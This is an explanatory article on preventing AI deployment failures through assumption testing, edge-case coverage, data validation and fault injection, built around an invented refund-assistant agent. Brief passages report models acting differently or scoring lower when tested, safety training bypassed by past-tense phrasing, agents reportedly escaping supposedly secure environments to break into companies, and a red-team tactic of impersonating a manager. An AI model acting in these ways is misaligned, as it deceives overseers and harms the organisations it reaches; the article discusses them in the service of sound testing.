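# Preventing AI deployment failures during development: assumption testing and edge-case coverage

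## Why AI systems that pass their tests fail in use

A deployment failure is harmful or unacceptable behaviour by an AI system in real use, including use inside the organisation that built it. For example, a shop's chatbot might promise customers a discount the shop does not offer, or a medical model might miss tumours at a hospital whose scanners differ from the ones used for its training data. Systems that fail like this have often passed their developers' tests. The tests may have relied on a false assumption, left out a condition that users later met, or produced a warning that nobody acted on. Much of the work of preventing deployment failures therefore happens before release, when problems are easier to fix. This work applies to conventional machine learning, in which a model sorts or scores its inputs, and to language-model agents, which take actions on someone's behalf.

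### How a model becomes a product

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) uses the example of a model that examines radiology scans for signs of cancer. Its developers start with scans whose diagnosis they already know and split them into three parts. On the training data, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the known answers. The developers use the validation data to compare versions of the model and pick the best one. They use the test data only at the end, to score the model. Test data are "held-out", meaning kept out of training, because a model can get every training case right just by memorising the answers.

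Language models go through a longer process, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, divides into six stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers collect and clean data, "pre-train" a model on billions or trillions of examples, and then train it further for particular uses, partly with feedback on its answers. Next, they combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make a system that people can use. They then release the system, and afterwards monitor and update it. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software. An agent is a system with tools and some freedom to choose its own steps, and the software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. One company may train the model and another may build a customer-service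 product on it, so the people who tested the model may know nothing about the product.

Testing a model also differs from testing ordinary software. A function that computes the next calendar date has a specification, and one wrong date is a bug. Nobody can write such a specification for "find the cancer in this image", which is why developers use machine learning for it. They accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and measure how often, but the resulting error rate is specific to the set of cases they tested.

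### What a held-out score covers

Suppose the cancer model gets 94% of its held-out scans right, and all the scans came from one hospital. The 94% is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more scans from that hospital, with the same machines and similar patients, but it is not evidence of how the model will do at a hospital across the country. Standard accuracy testing rests on what Kästner calls an "often unstated assumption" that the training and test data come from the same source, and that this source represents the cases the system will meet in use.

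Testing on held-out data cannot show whether the data resemble what the system will receive in use, because developers usually collect the data first and split it afterwards. Any quirk in the collection then appears in both the training and the test data. In an example from Kästner, medical scans carried the scanner's identification number, and some models learned to use it to tell mobile scanners from stationary ones. Hospitals use mobile scanners for patients too ill to move, who are more likely to have cancer, so the number helped the models as much on the held-out scans as on the training scans. It would be useless in hospitals that assign their scanners differently.

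Held-out scores can also overstate how well a model will do on new data from the same source. Kästner reprints a small demonstration that uses 200 cases, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. No model can do better than 50% on new cases. But if the programmer picks the 25 features that best match the labels before setting the test cases aside, information about those cases leaks into the model, and the test score rises to 76%. Scores can also be too high when scans of one patient are in both the training and the test data, since the model can then recognise the patient instead of the disease. And a team that checks its test score, improves the model and tests again on the same cases slowly begins to fit the model to those cases.

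An average can also hide failures. *Model Correctness and Accuracy*, a set of slides from the course that goes with the textbook, describes a program that answers "no cancer" for everybody. If 5 out of 10,000 people have cancer, the program is right 9,995 times but finds none of the 5.

It is hard to say which cases a language model's test score covers, because the training data include so much of the world's text that developers can barely tell what would be unfamiliar to the model. The data may also contain the test questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap.

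### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. They trace this gap to several weaknesses in testing.

Some tests do not measure what their makers intend. Multiple-choice questions often let a model find the right answer by a shortcut. Models can also score lower in a test than elsewhere, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Other tests measure something real that has little to do with behaviour in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues review, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the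 more reliable versions. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Finally, nobody can list in advance all the ways people will use a general-purpose system. Researchers got past some models' safety training, for example, by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

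Bengio and colleagues infer from the warm models that some harms surface only during deployment, which seems too pessimistic for this case. The researchers found the errors by experiment, without needing to release the models; the benchmarks missed them because they lacked the right questions. The medical study supports the inference better because its evidence comes from use. Together, the two studies suggest that better tests would close part of the gap but not all of it, and they do not show how large that part is.

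The review covers research published before December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, but the gap has not obviously narrowed. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the safety organisation FAR.AI of a meeting it held in July 2026, mentions evaluations that give models a fraction of the computing power they get in real use, and benchmarks on which models have surpassed the experts who grade them.

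Testing before release is still worthwhile. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that in other industries, evaluation improved safety because it tracked real-world risks, and finding risks early left more and cheaper ways to reduce them. The paper also calls for monitoring after release, partly because monitoring improves later tests. For example, reports in a US database of medical-device incidents revealed racial disparities in device failures and informed new guidelines on who should be represented in trials before such devices are sold.

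### An example: the refund assistant

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example, an online shop's refund assistant. The assistant is a language-model agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds, up to $200 without a person's approval. It handles 50,000 conversations a month, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations will occur about 50 times a month, and each could cost the shop as much as $200 before anyone notices.

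The shop has reason to care about more than the average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents repeating a task tended to choose similar kinds of action each time, but in varying sequences. A refund assistant that pays before checking the order has failed, even though it took the same two actions as one that checked first. The paper also found that the reliability of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

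An *assumption* is a statement about data, users, software or surroundings that must be true for the system, or a test of it, to work as claimed. For example, the assistant may rely on the order database showing every refund already paid. An *edge case* is an input or situation that is rare or at the limit of what the system is meant to handle, such as a request for exactly $200. Unusual combinations of ordinary conditions are also edge cases, and they are easier to overlook because no single condition looks strange.

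*Coverage* is the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or behaviours that the tests exercise. If the team lists 40 combinations of payment method and reason for return, and its tests include 30 of them, coverage is 75%. Coverage is measured only against that list, so a payment method that nobody thought of does not lower it. A *slice* is a subset of cases that share a property and are scored separately. If one in twenty test conversations is in Spanish and the rest are in English, the assistant could handle 97% of the English ones correctly but only 57% of the Spanish ones, and still score 95% overall.

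All of these scores require a *test oracle*, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. It can be a known answer, a rule, a person or a grading model. The shop's written policy and the order record are enough to check the size of a refund. Judging whether a refusal was polite takes a human reader or another model, and both make mistakes. The slides *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, from the same course as the ones above, call the general difficulty the "oracle problem". *Adversarial testing*, or red teaming, is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make the system fail. For example, a tester might pose as a manager of the shop and ask the assistant to lift the $200 limit.

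### Three ways testing misses a failure

When a system passes its tests but fails in use, it helps to ask what the team knew before release. The team may have believed something false, never tested the condition that caused the failure, or seen the problem and released the system anyway. Each cause needs a different remedy, so a team that responds to every failure by adding test cases will fix only some of them.

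*An assumption was false.* The shop's team tests the assistant on a copy of the order database in which refunds appear immediately. The live database adds them overnight, so a customer who writes twice on the same day is refunded twice. More tests on the same copy would not have caught this. Teams can also wrongly assume that the test environment is secure. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into companies from internal environments that were supposedly secure.

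Some AI systems fail in use because the team never tested a particular combination of conditions. For example, a team may test a refund assistant on orders paid partly by gift card and on returns of only some items, but never on both together. When a customer returns one of three items from an order paid half by gift card, the assistant refunds the entire card payment. More testing would have helped only if someone had thought of the combination or had a method for generating it.

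Testing a bare model also does not test the agent that someone later builds from it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that the size of the difference cannot be predicted from one format alone. A shop that picks its model by a published safety score therefore has to test the assistant with its tools attached, because it cannot allow for them by subtracting a few points from the score. This is more pressing for agents because people have fewer chances to step in before an error does harm. Bengio and colleagues list, among other documented failures, a chatbot that referred to a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. If that chatbot had been able to pay out money, it might have paid a passenger the difference in fare.

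*The developer overruled a warning.* During a trial, two reviewers report that the refund assistant pays refunds that the policy rules out when customers keep insisting. The average score is above the pass mark and the launch is a week away, so the product manager goes ahead. Soon customers are telling one another how to get these refunds. Similarly, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model although some testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

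In the trial, the tests worked but the decision that followed was wrong, so better tests would not have helped. Commercial pressure affects such decisions. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Still, in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is also easy to judge these decisions unfairly in hindsight, because reviewers raise many concerns that come to nothing and people remember the ones that come true. A product manager with two worried reviewers and a good average score needs a way, agreed before the results are in, to tell which concerns should stop a launch.

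## Finding and recording the assumptions a system depends on

The refund assistant paid some customers twice because its team assumed that the test copy of the order database behaved like the live one. Probably nobody on the team would have defended that assumption if a colleague had asked about it. A team can routinely raise such questions by going through the system's goals and working out what else must be true for the system to achieve them.

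### The world and the machine

The software engineer Michael Jackson reduced this exercise to a short formula. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, a computer running the developers' program, from the environment, the part of the world that the machine is supposed to affect. A requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment. A specification, S, describes how the machine must behave at its edge, in terms of the signals it receives and sends. The environment assertions, E, are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. The formula is:

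E, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that one can deduce R from E and S. In Jackson's example, a lift must stop level with a floor, and the specification is to switch the motor off when the floor's sensor comes on. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. It halts a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough. If wear in the machinery let the car coast for 12 inches, it would stop 3.75 inches too high and passengers could trip. The program would have no bug, so testing it alone would never reveal the problem.

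Jackson requires that R be deducible from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment, which a team can use as a test for missing assumptions. Suppose the shop must never refund more than a customer paid, and the specification is to pay a refund only if the order record shows no earlier one. The requirement does not follow unless the record shows every refund already paid, so that assumption belongs in E, where somebody can check it.

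Sometimes no program can satisfy the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request when the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so the customer needs different equipment. Similarly, an assistant that sees only typed messages cannot ensure that refunds go to the person who placed the order, so the shop has to add a login.

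E also has to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running. Few customers may ask for a second refund today, when they have to wait for a human to reply, but more may try when an assistant pays within a minute. Last year's messages are therefore weak evidence of what customers will send next year.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw ran off the end of a wet runway and hit an embankment, killing one of the pilots and a passenger. The official report, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), describes when the plane's braking devices could deploy. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the plane, would deploy only if weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears. The ground spoilers, panels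 that rise from the wings, needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. Compressing each absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kg.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked right against the crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the extra speed kept lift on the wings, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then neither device would work, and the crew could not override the rule.

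In Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the reversers should work on the ground and never in the air, and the specification was to release them when both absorbers signalled compression. The assumption connecting the two was that the plane is on the ground exactly when both absorbers are compressed. It was true that the plane was on the ground whenever both were compressed, and this guards against reverse thrust in flight. But for nine seconds the plane was on the ground without both absorbers being compressed. "On the ground" is itself hard to apply to a plane with one gear down. Jackson warns about such terms, using the example of whether a cancelled flight counts as a "flight", and recommends writing down a rule for recognising what each basic term refers to.

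The accident has become a standard teaching case and has been simplified in the retelling. *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, attributes the problem to the assumptions and says the either-or rule controlled the reversers, although it controlled only the spoilers. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. They landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission treated the braking design as a contributing factor, along with a manual that gave no landing distances for faster approaches. It also calculated that the plane needed roughly 310 more metres to stop, and the plane had travelled 755 metres with the spoilers and reversers locked. The false assumption seems to have used up the distance that might have let the plane stop despite the pilots' mistakes.

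### A machine-learning case

*Gathering Requirements* applies the same scheme to a smartwatch that detects when an elderly wearer falls. The requirement is that the watch calls for help after a fall. The specification is that when the model reports a fall, the watch waits 30 seconds and then calls, unless the wearer has pressed "I'm fine". For this to work, the sensors must follow the wearer's movements, the contact details must be right, and responders must come. People who press "I'm fine" must also be fine, which is doubtful, because some will be too embarrassed to accept help. If the developers later use those button presses as training labels, some real falls will be labelled as false alarms in the next model's training data. The chapter proposes letting wearers choose between "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now".

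The watch also depends on the assumption that the recorded cases resemble those in use, which underlies any held-out score. This assumption may be false if the developers recorded falls in only one network of senior homes, because a plush carpet in a wearer's own home changes the pattern of acceleration. The recordings also shape S, since the model's specification amounts to "report a fall when the readings resemble these examples".

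A model also makes mistakes, so nobody can prove that every fall will trigger a call. The formula is still useful if the team states the requirement as a rate, such as 95 calls for every 100 falls. The team can then measure the rate on test data, and it adds to E the assumption that those data resemble future use.

### What practitioners do with assumptions

For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners, chosen from 52 people who answered a call on Slack and LinkedIn. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists, five were managers, and the rest included a designer and an ethicist. In interviews of about an hour, the researchers asked participants how they understood, found and handled assumptions in their own work. Because people cannot easily report assumptions they do not know they make, the researchers then asked them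 to analyse aloud passages from the documentation of three language models (PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2).

The interviewees did not agree on what an assumption was. Some thought of assumptions as fixed background to the project. One developer, for example, assumed that numbers can model human behaviour, because otherwise there would be no work to do. People seldom examined assumptions of this kind and often did not say what they were for. Others tied assumptions to a particular part of the work, such as data quality. This made assumptions easier to find, but it was also easy to excuse leaving them unchecked. One scientist said the team lacked the "bandwidth" to check everything.

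Most teams had no set time for reviewing their assumptions and went back to them only when a result surprised them. One team, for example, began to suspect data leakage when its model scored better than expected. This habit misses false assumptions that produce a plausible score. If a shop expects its assistant to get 95% of cases right and the test score is 95%, nobody will check the assumptions behind it.

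Interviewees recorded assumptions informally, some in a section of the requirements document and others in change logs. A few had seen dedicated trackers, but these mostly held a short description and an owner, and rarely the reasoning. One technical lead said they had forgotten what the notes meant. A data scientist regarded the safety reports published with language models as just "terms and conditions".

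Mothilal and colleagues propose recording each assumption with its target, the conclusion it supports. Their table separates assumptions about what the target means, which action to choose, and whether that action will achieve the target. They try this on the PaLM 2 report, which gives "No" as the answer to whether its developers prioritized any group of annotators, the people who label data. Taking inclusive hiring as the target, they find three assumptions behind the answer: that groups are equally represented to begin with, that doing nothing is better than adjusting the balance, and that hiring without priorities turns out inclusive. Readers can dispute each of these assumptions more easily than a bare "No".

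The researchers have not yet tested whether the table helps anyone. They also used a small sample, chosen for relevant experience, so the study shows ways that records go wrong but not how common those problems are. But recording the target takes only one extra column, and Jackson's formula gives an independent reason to do it, since an assumption matters because of the requirement that depends on it.

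### Ways to bring assumptions out

The easiest method is to start from the result each requirement describes and keep asking what had to happen just before it. For the shop's customer to get the money back, the card must still be open, the payment service must have received the right amount, the assistant must have read the right order, and that order must belong to the person writing. Each answer is either something the team's software guarantees or an assumption. Requirements engineers call the completed chain a satisfaction argument. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses these arguments alongside the questioning of assumptions.

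Reading backwards follows the route to success, so it can miss things that happen off that route. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which US military engineers introduced in the 1940s, the team instead lists every component, the ways each could fail, and the effect of each failure. In a common version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores. An out-of-date order record might get 5 × 6 × 8 = 240, while a payment to a thief who has taken over a customer's account might get 9 × 2 × 6 = 108. The scores are opinions, and multiplying them can push a rare but severe failure far down the list. The method also focuses on broken parts, whereas the trouble in Warsaw came from devices that were working as designed.

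A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry for finding deviations from what the designers intended. A group applies a fixed set of guide words to one step of the process. Here are six of them applied to the step "the assistant refunds the customer's card".

| Guide word | Possible deviation | Assumption it brings out |
|---|---|---|
| No | The payment service times out and no money moves | The assistant can tell a failed payment from a slow one |
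| More | The refund includes a delivery charge that the shop keeps | The order total separates goods from delivery |
| Part of | The money moves but the order record does not change | Paying and recording always happen together |
| Reverse | The service charges the card | Both programs read a minus sign in the same way |
| Other than | The money goes to a closed account | The original card still works |
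| Late | The return period ends while a refund awaits approval | The date of the request decides who is eligible |

The words are deliberately mechanical. "Reverse" sounds silly for a refund until somebody remembers that one program writes refunds as negative numbers.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, suits agents particularly well because it covers accidents in which no component fails. The team first names the losses it wants to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets. Next, it checks each control action for four ways it could be unsafe: the controller does not act when it should, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, an AI assistant might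 pay for an order twice because the first payment timed out and it tried again, or because the order record was a day old.

The diagram also includes people. Refunds above $200 go to a supervisor, and if the supervisor sees only the assistant's summary of the case, the approval depends on the assumption that the summary is accurate. A list of software components could easily omit that assumption. STPA takes more time than the other methods, so a small shop might reasonably use it only for the steps that move money.

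### The premortem and its 30%

In a premortem, the team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that projects fail partly because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning. The shop's project manager might ask the team to imagine that, three months after launch, the shop has switched the assistant off. Everyone writes down reasons alone, then they read them out one at a time, starting with the manager, until the list is complete. The manager uses the list to revise the plan. In one of Klein's cases, a previously silent member of a team building software for military air-campaign planners pointed out that it would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut that solved this, but had been reluctant to mention it.

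The common claim that premortems make teams 30% better at foreseeing problems overstates the result of a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter that compares the study with Klein's description of it, people who imagined an event as certain produced about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The study therefore does not support the word "correctly" in Klein's statement that imagining an event as past "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

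Later experiments come closer to showing that premortems help teams find risks. *The premortem* describes a 2016 study by Gallop and Bischoff, in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the historical case on which the exercise was based.

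It is less clear whether teams act on what they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure. These often included the complexity of their games, but few teams then made their games simpler. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results or pursuing personal goals. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but people blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck, and took no more action to improve their results.

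The result comes from individuals, so it may not carry over to a software team. If it does, a premortem should work well for finding assumptions about customers, suppliers and other outside conditions, but less well for finding faults in the team's own design. A manager could correct for that by asking everyone to give at least one reason for the imagined failure that lies in their own work.

### Ranking what turns up

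Together these methods can easily produce a hundred assumptions, too many to check with equal care. Assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army, sorts them by two criteria. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. It is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false during the life of the plan. Assumptions that meet both criteria come first. One that is load-bearing but not vulnerable may need only a single check, and one that is vulnerable but not load-bearing can wait.

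An assumption's vulnerability is easy to misjudge because people tend to picture normal conditions. *Gathering Requirements* calls the conditions used to detect a landing on Flight 2904 "pretty safe bets", and they were safe on a calm, dry runway. It is more useful to ask in what circumstances an assumption would fail, and what else would be happening then, than to ask how likely it is to fail. When Flight 2904 landed in Warsaw, the wind that kept the left landing gear lightly loaded also made it urgent to brake early.

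RAND's method adds three kinds of response. Suppose the shop assumes that its supplier will not change the language model without notice. A signpost is an early sign that the assumption may fail, such as an announcement that the supplier is retiring a version. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as signing a contract that fixes the version for a year. A hedging action prepares the shop in case the assumption fails, such as keeping its tests ready to run on a replacement model.

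### A register for the refund assistant

An assumption register lists each assumption with its owner, a check, and the consequence if it proves false. The register below also gives the requirement that each assumption supports. The team has put the most urgent assumptions first.

| Requirement | Assumption | Owner | Check | If it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customer gets the same refund twice | The order database shows every refund already paid | Payments engineer | Pay a small refund on the live system and look it up at once, then an hour later | The assistant reads the payment service's own records |
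| Refunds go only to the buyer | The person writing placed the order | Security lead | Testers ask for refunds knowing only an order number | Customers must log in first |
| No order gets more than $200 without approval | The payment service enforces the limit on the order's total | Payments engineer | Request $201, then two refunds of $150 on one order | No launch until the service enforces it |
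| Launch decisions rest on realistic scores | Test conversations resemble customers' messages | Data analyst | Compare languages, lengths and reasons for return with last month's messages | Add the missing cases, or launch only where the tests apply |
| Behaviour stays as tested | The supplier will not change the model without notice | Product manager | Read the contract and log the model version daily | Rerun all tests before using the new version |

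Each check can fail, unlike an entry such as "team to confirm". The third row needs two requests because a $201 request tests only the simplest way past the limit. A customer who asks for $150 twice might get $300 if the limit applies to each payment separately. The team can turn the fourth row into an automated check on incoming data and reuse the whole list in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to release.

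The last column matters most when people are under pressure to launch. A designer told Mothilal and colleagues about a risk questionnaire that led to a written control plan. The designer's coworkers objected that a team could propose a horrific system and still get it through by writing that it would mitigate the risks. A register can decay in the same way if people write "monitor closely", which commits the shop to very little, instead of "customers must log in first", which commits it to work and perhaps to a later launch.

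### Assumptions nobody thinks of

One objection to recording assumptions is that the dangerous ones are those nobody thinks to write down. Jackson's own account supports this, since he holds that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. No team can complete E, and a neat table may leave people more confident than they should be. The shop also can't work out what fraction of its assumptions the five rows cover, because nobody knows the total.

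But often someone did know about a problem that "nobody thought of", and nobody raised it. One member of the team knew about the laptop problem, and the shop's database administrator presumably knows that refunds arrive overnight. Asking the people who run neighbouring systems will catch some of these cases. HAZOP and STPA go further by generating questions from the structure of the process, so they depend less on anyone remembering the right fact.

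A design that relies on fewer assumptions is the better defence against those that remain hidden. If the payment service itself caps refunds at $200 per order, the shop no longer has to assume that the assistant will resist every argument a customer might invent. After the Warsaw accident, the Main Commission similarly asked the manufacturer to study an emergency control that would let pilots use the spoilers and reversers even when the plane's logic blocked them. With such a control, a pilot could also deploy the reversers in the air by mistake. The shop faces a similar trade-off, with less at stake, when it decides which staff may override the cap.

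## Checking assumptions about data, software and test environments

For the first row of the shop's register, the engineer issues a small refund on the live system and checks whether it appears in the order database. The engineer has to decide beforehand how soon it must appear, say within a minute, because people who have already seen a slow result tend to accept it.

The engineer should also make sure that the check can fail. It should pass on the test copy of the database and fail on the live one, which has an overnight delay. If it passes on both, the engineer has probably connected to the copy twice.

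### Rules for records

The simplest data checks come from a schema, which lists the fields a record should have and the values each may take. Part of a schema for the shop's orders could look like this.

| Field | Rule | What a violation could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Order total | A whole number of cents, at least 500 | Another program sent dollars |
| Refunded so far | Between 0 and the order total, never blank | The database has not recorded a refund yet |
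| Currency | US or Canadian dollars | The shop has started selling somewhere new |
| Delivery date | Not before the order date | Two programs use different time zones |

The minimum is 500 because the shop's cheapest item costs $5. A program that mistakenly sends dollars instead of cents would record a $60 order as 60, which is a valid whole number but below the minimum. A $600 order would still pass as 600, so the rule catches most of these errors but not all. If an order fails the currency rule, though, the data may be right and the rule out of date, so a person has to decide which to change.

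Programs often fill in missing values, so a check for them has to run first. A blank under "refunded so far" could mean that the shop has refunded nothing or that nobody knows yet. If a program turns blanks into zeros, an unknown amount looks the same as no refund, and a range check won't catch the error because zero is a permitted value.

Software can apply such rules to every record. TensorFlow's data-validation library, for example, flags missing features (model inputs), values out of range and values of the wrong type. According to *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, Amazon's Deequ can also profile a large dataset and suggest rules that fit it. Someone still has to review the suggestions, because they fit the mistakes in the data too. If a few of last year's orders were in dollars, the suggested minimum for the order total will be far too low.

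*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google built to find data errors in its own machine learning products. The TensorFlow library uses some of the same techniques. By 2019 hundreds of product teams were using the system, and Breck and colleagues reported that it caught errors early and saved engineers time in tracking them down. This is good evidence that data errors were common enough at Google to justify searching for them automatically. It is weaker evidence of how much the search improved the products, because it comes from the people who built the system and doesn't include a comparison with teams that didn't use it.

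### Leakage and mismatched features

A team can often count the overlap between its training and test data. For a model that reads cancer scans, the team can list the patient IDs in each set and check that none appear in both. Checking only for identical scans would not be enough, because two scans of the same patient are different files. The shop does not train its own language model, but it puts sample conversations in the assistant's instructions. If any of these are also in the test set, the assistant will already have the answers to those test cases.

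Another check finds some leaks without the team having to guess where they are. The team randomly shuffles the diagnoses among the patients and repeats the whole process, including the choice of features. The model now has nothing real to learn, so its test score should drop to the level of guessing. The leak in Kästner's demonstration with random labels would have kept the score well above that. But the check misses shortcuts such as the scanner's identification number. Shuffling also breaks the link between the scanner and the diagnosis, so the score drops as expected even when the real model uses the shortcut.

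Features can also differ between training and use because different programs compute them. Suppose the developers of the fall-detecting watch calculate a fall's duration from the timestamps in their recordings, while the program on the watch counts readings and assumes there are 100 per second. If the watch takes only 50 per second to save battery, the program will record a 0.6-second fall as lasting 0.3 seconds. Both durations are plausible, so a range rule would accept either.

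To find such differences, the team saves the raw readings and the computed features for a few hundred live cases, recomputes the features from the same readings with the training program, and compares the two sets. Any difference larger than rounding error is a failure. The team has to compare the features case by case, because the averages would still match exactly if the live program attached every reading to the wrong wearer.

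### Measuring how far test data are from live data

The fourth row of the register assumes that the test conversations resemble customers' messages. No two sets of messages are identical, so the shop needs a measure of how different they are. One simple measure is the total variation distance. If a category makes up a share p of one dataset and q of the other, the distance is half the sum of the differences over all the categories:

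d = ½ (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

It runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the datasets have no category in common. The following example applies it to customers' reasons for wanting a refund.

| Reason | Test conversations | Last month's messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Damaged | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Changed mind | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
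| Never arrived | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The differences add up to 30 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.15. So 15% of the test conversations would need a different reason for the two columns to match.

Whether a distance of 0.15 is large depends on the size of the test set. If the shop had drawn 200 conversations at random from last month's messages, chance alone would typically give a distance of about 0.05, so 0.15 suggests a real difference. With only 20 conversations, chance would typically give about 0.15, so the same result would be little evidence of one.

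The distance also does not show how much the difference matters. Suppose the assistant handles 60% of cases correctly when the parcel never arrived and 95% of all other cases. Its score on the test conversations is 91.5%. If the shop weights the same results by last month's shares, the score falls to about 86%, which is a better forecast. If the assistant handled every kind of case equally well, reweighting would not change the score, even though the distance would be the same.

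A team that compares each month only with the month before can miss a slow change. A shift of 0.02 every month would never trigger an alarm set at 0.05, but after a year the total shift could be as much as 0.24. Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for developers, recommends comparing each new version of a model with both the previous version and a fixed threshold to guard against a similar problem. The shop can likewise keep one month's messages as a fixed reference.

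Finally, the distance covers only the categories someone chose to compare. The shares of gift-card orders and of partial returns could both match exactly even if the test set contained no partial return of a gift-card order.

### Contracts with other programs

The assistant also depends on other companies' software. A contract test checks that a program still accepts the requests and returns the replies that its users rely on. These tests matter more when a language model reads the replies. If the payment service renames a field, an ordinary program will usually crash and somebody will notice, but a language model may guess what the new field means and continue.

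A fault test goes further by making a component fail on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. The shop could use one test of each kind for refunds.

| | Contract test | Fault test |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The payment service reads amounts in cents and limits refunds to $200 per order | A lost confirmation never leads to a second payment |
| Setup | A $300 order | An $80 order; the service pays, but the test software holds back its reply |
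| Action | Request 15,000 cents, then another 15,000 | A customer asks for a refund, then asks if it has gone through |
| Pass | The service pays $150 once and rejects the second request | The service's records show one payment of $80, and the assistant claims nothing that they do not support |

The contract test does not involve the language model, so it takes seconds and should give the same result every time. The fault test does involve the model, whose choices vary, so a single pass is weak evidence. Both tests would normally run on a test account that the payment service provides, which assumes that the test account behaves like the live service. The shop has already lost money on a similar assumption, so it should temporarily lower the limit and repeat the contract test with a small live order.

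### Breaking tools on purpose

Developers can inject faults into an agent's work by putting a small program between the model and its tools. In *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which includes customer-support and shopping tasks, this program sometimes returns an error without running the tool, and sometimes runs the tool and alters the response. The first kind of fault can't show whether an agent would issue the same refund twice, because no money has moved when the agent tries again. To test for that, developers have to let the refund go through and then drop the confirmation.

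Some faults are much easier for an agent to notice than others. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) separates loud failures, which the agent can read in a tool's reply, from quiet ones, which it has to infer. A timeout is a loud failure, whereas a tool that returns yesterday's order record fails quietly because the record looks just like today's.

Faults that produce no error seem to be the harder problem. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded the replies that agents got from their tools, then ran the tasks again with a fault in one of the replies. They used 12 types of fault and 120 scenarios. The best of five agents passed 105 scenarios and the weakest 77, and the agents usually failed by confidently using wrong information, not by crashing. Retrying after a timeout raised the weakest agent's success rate to 100%, from as low as 30%. With stale data, it succeeded only three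 or four times in ten, whatever remedy the researchers tried. Retrying doesn't help if the database returns the same old answer, so the shop's register lists a different source of records as the remedy.

The shop can test for this by giving the assistant yesterday's record of an order refunded this morning. The test fails if a second refund goes out. To test an empty reply, the shop can make the order search return nothing for an order that exists. The assistant may search again or pass the case to a person, but it fails if it tells the customer the order doesn't exist.

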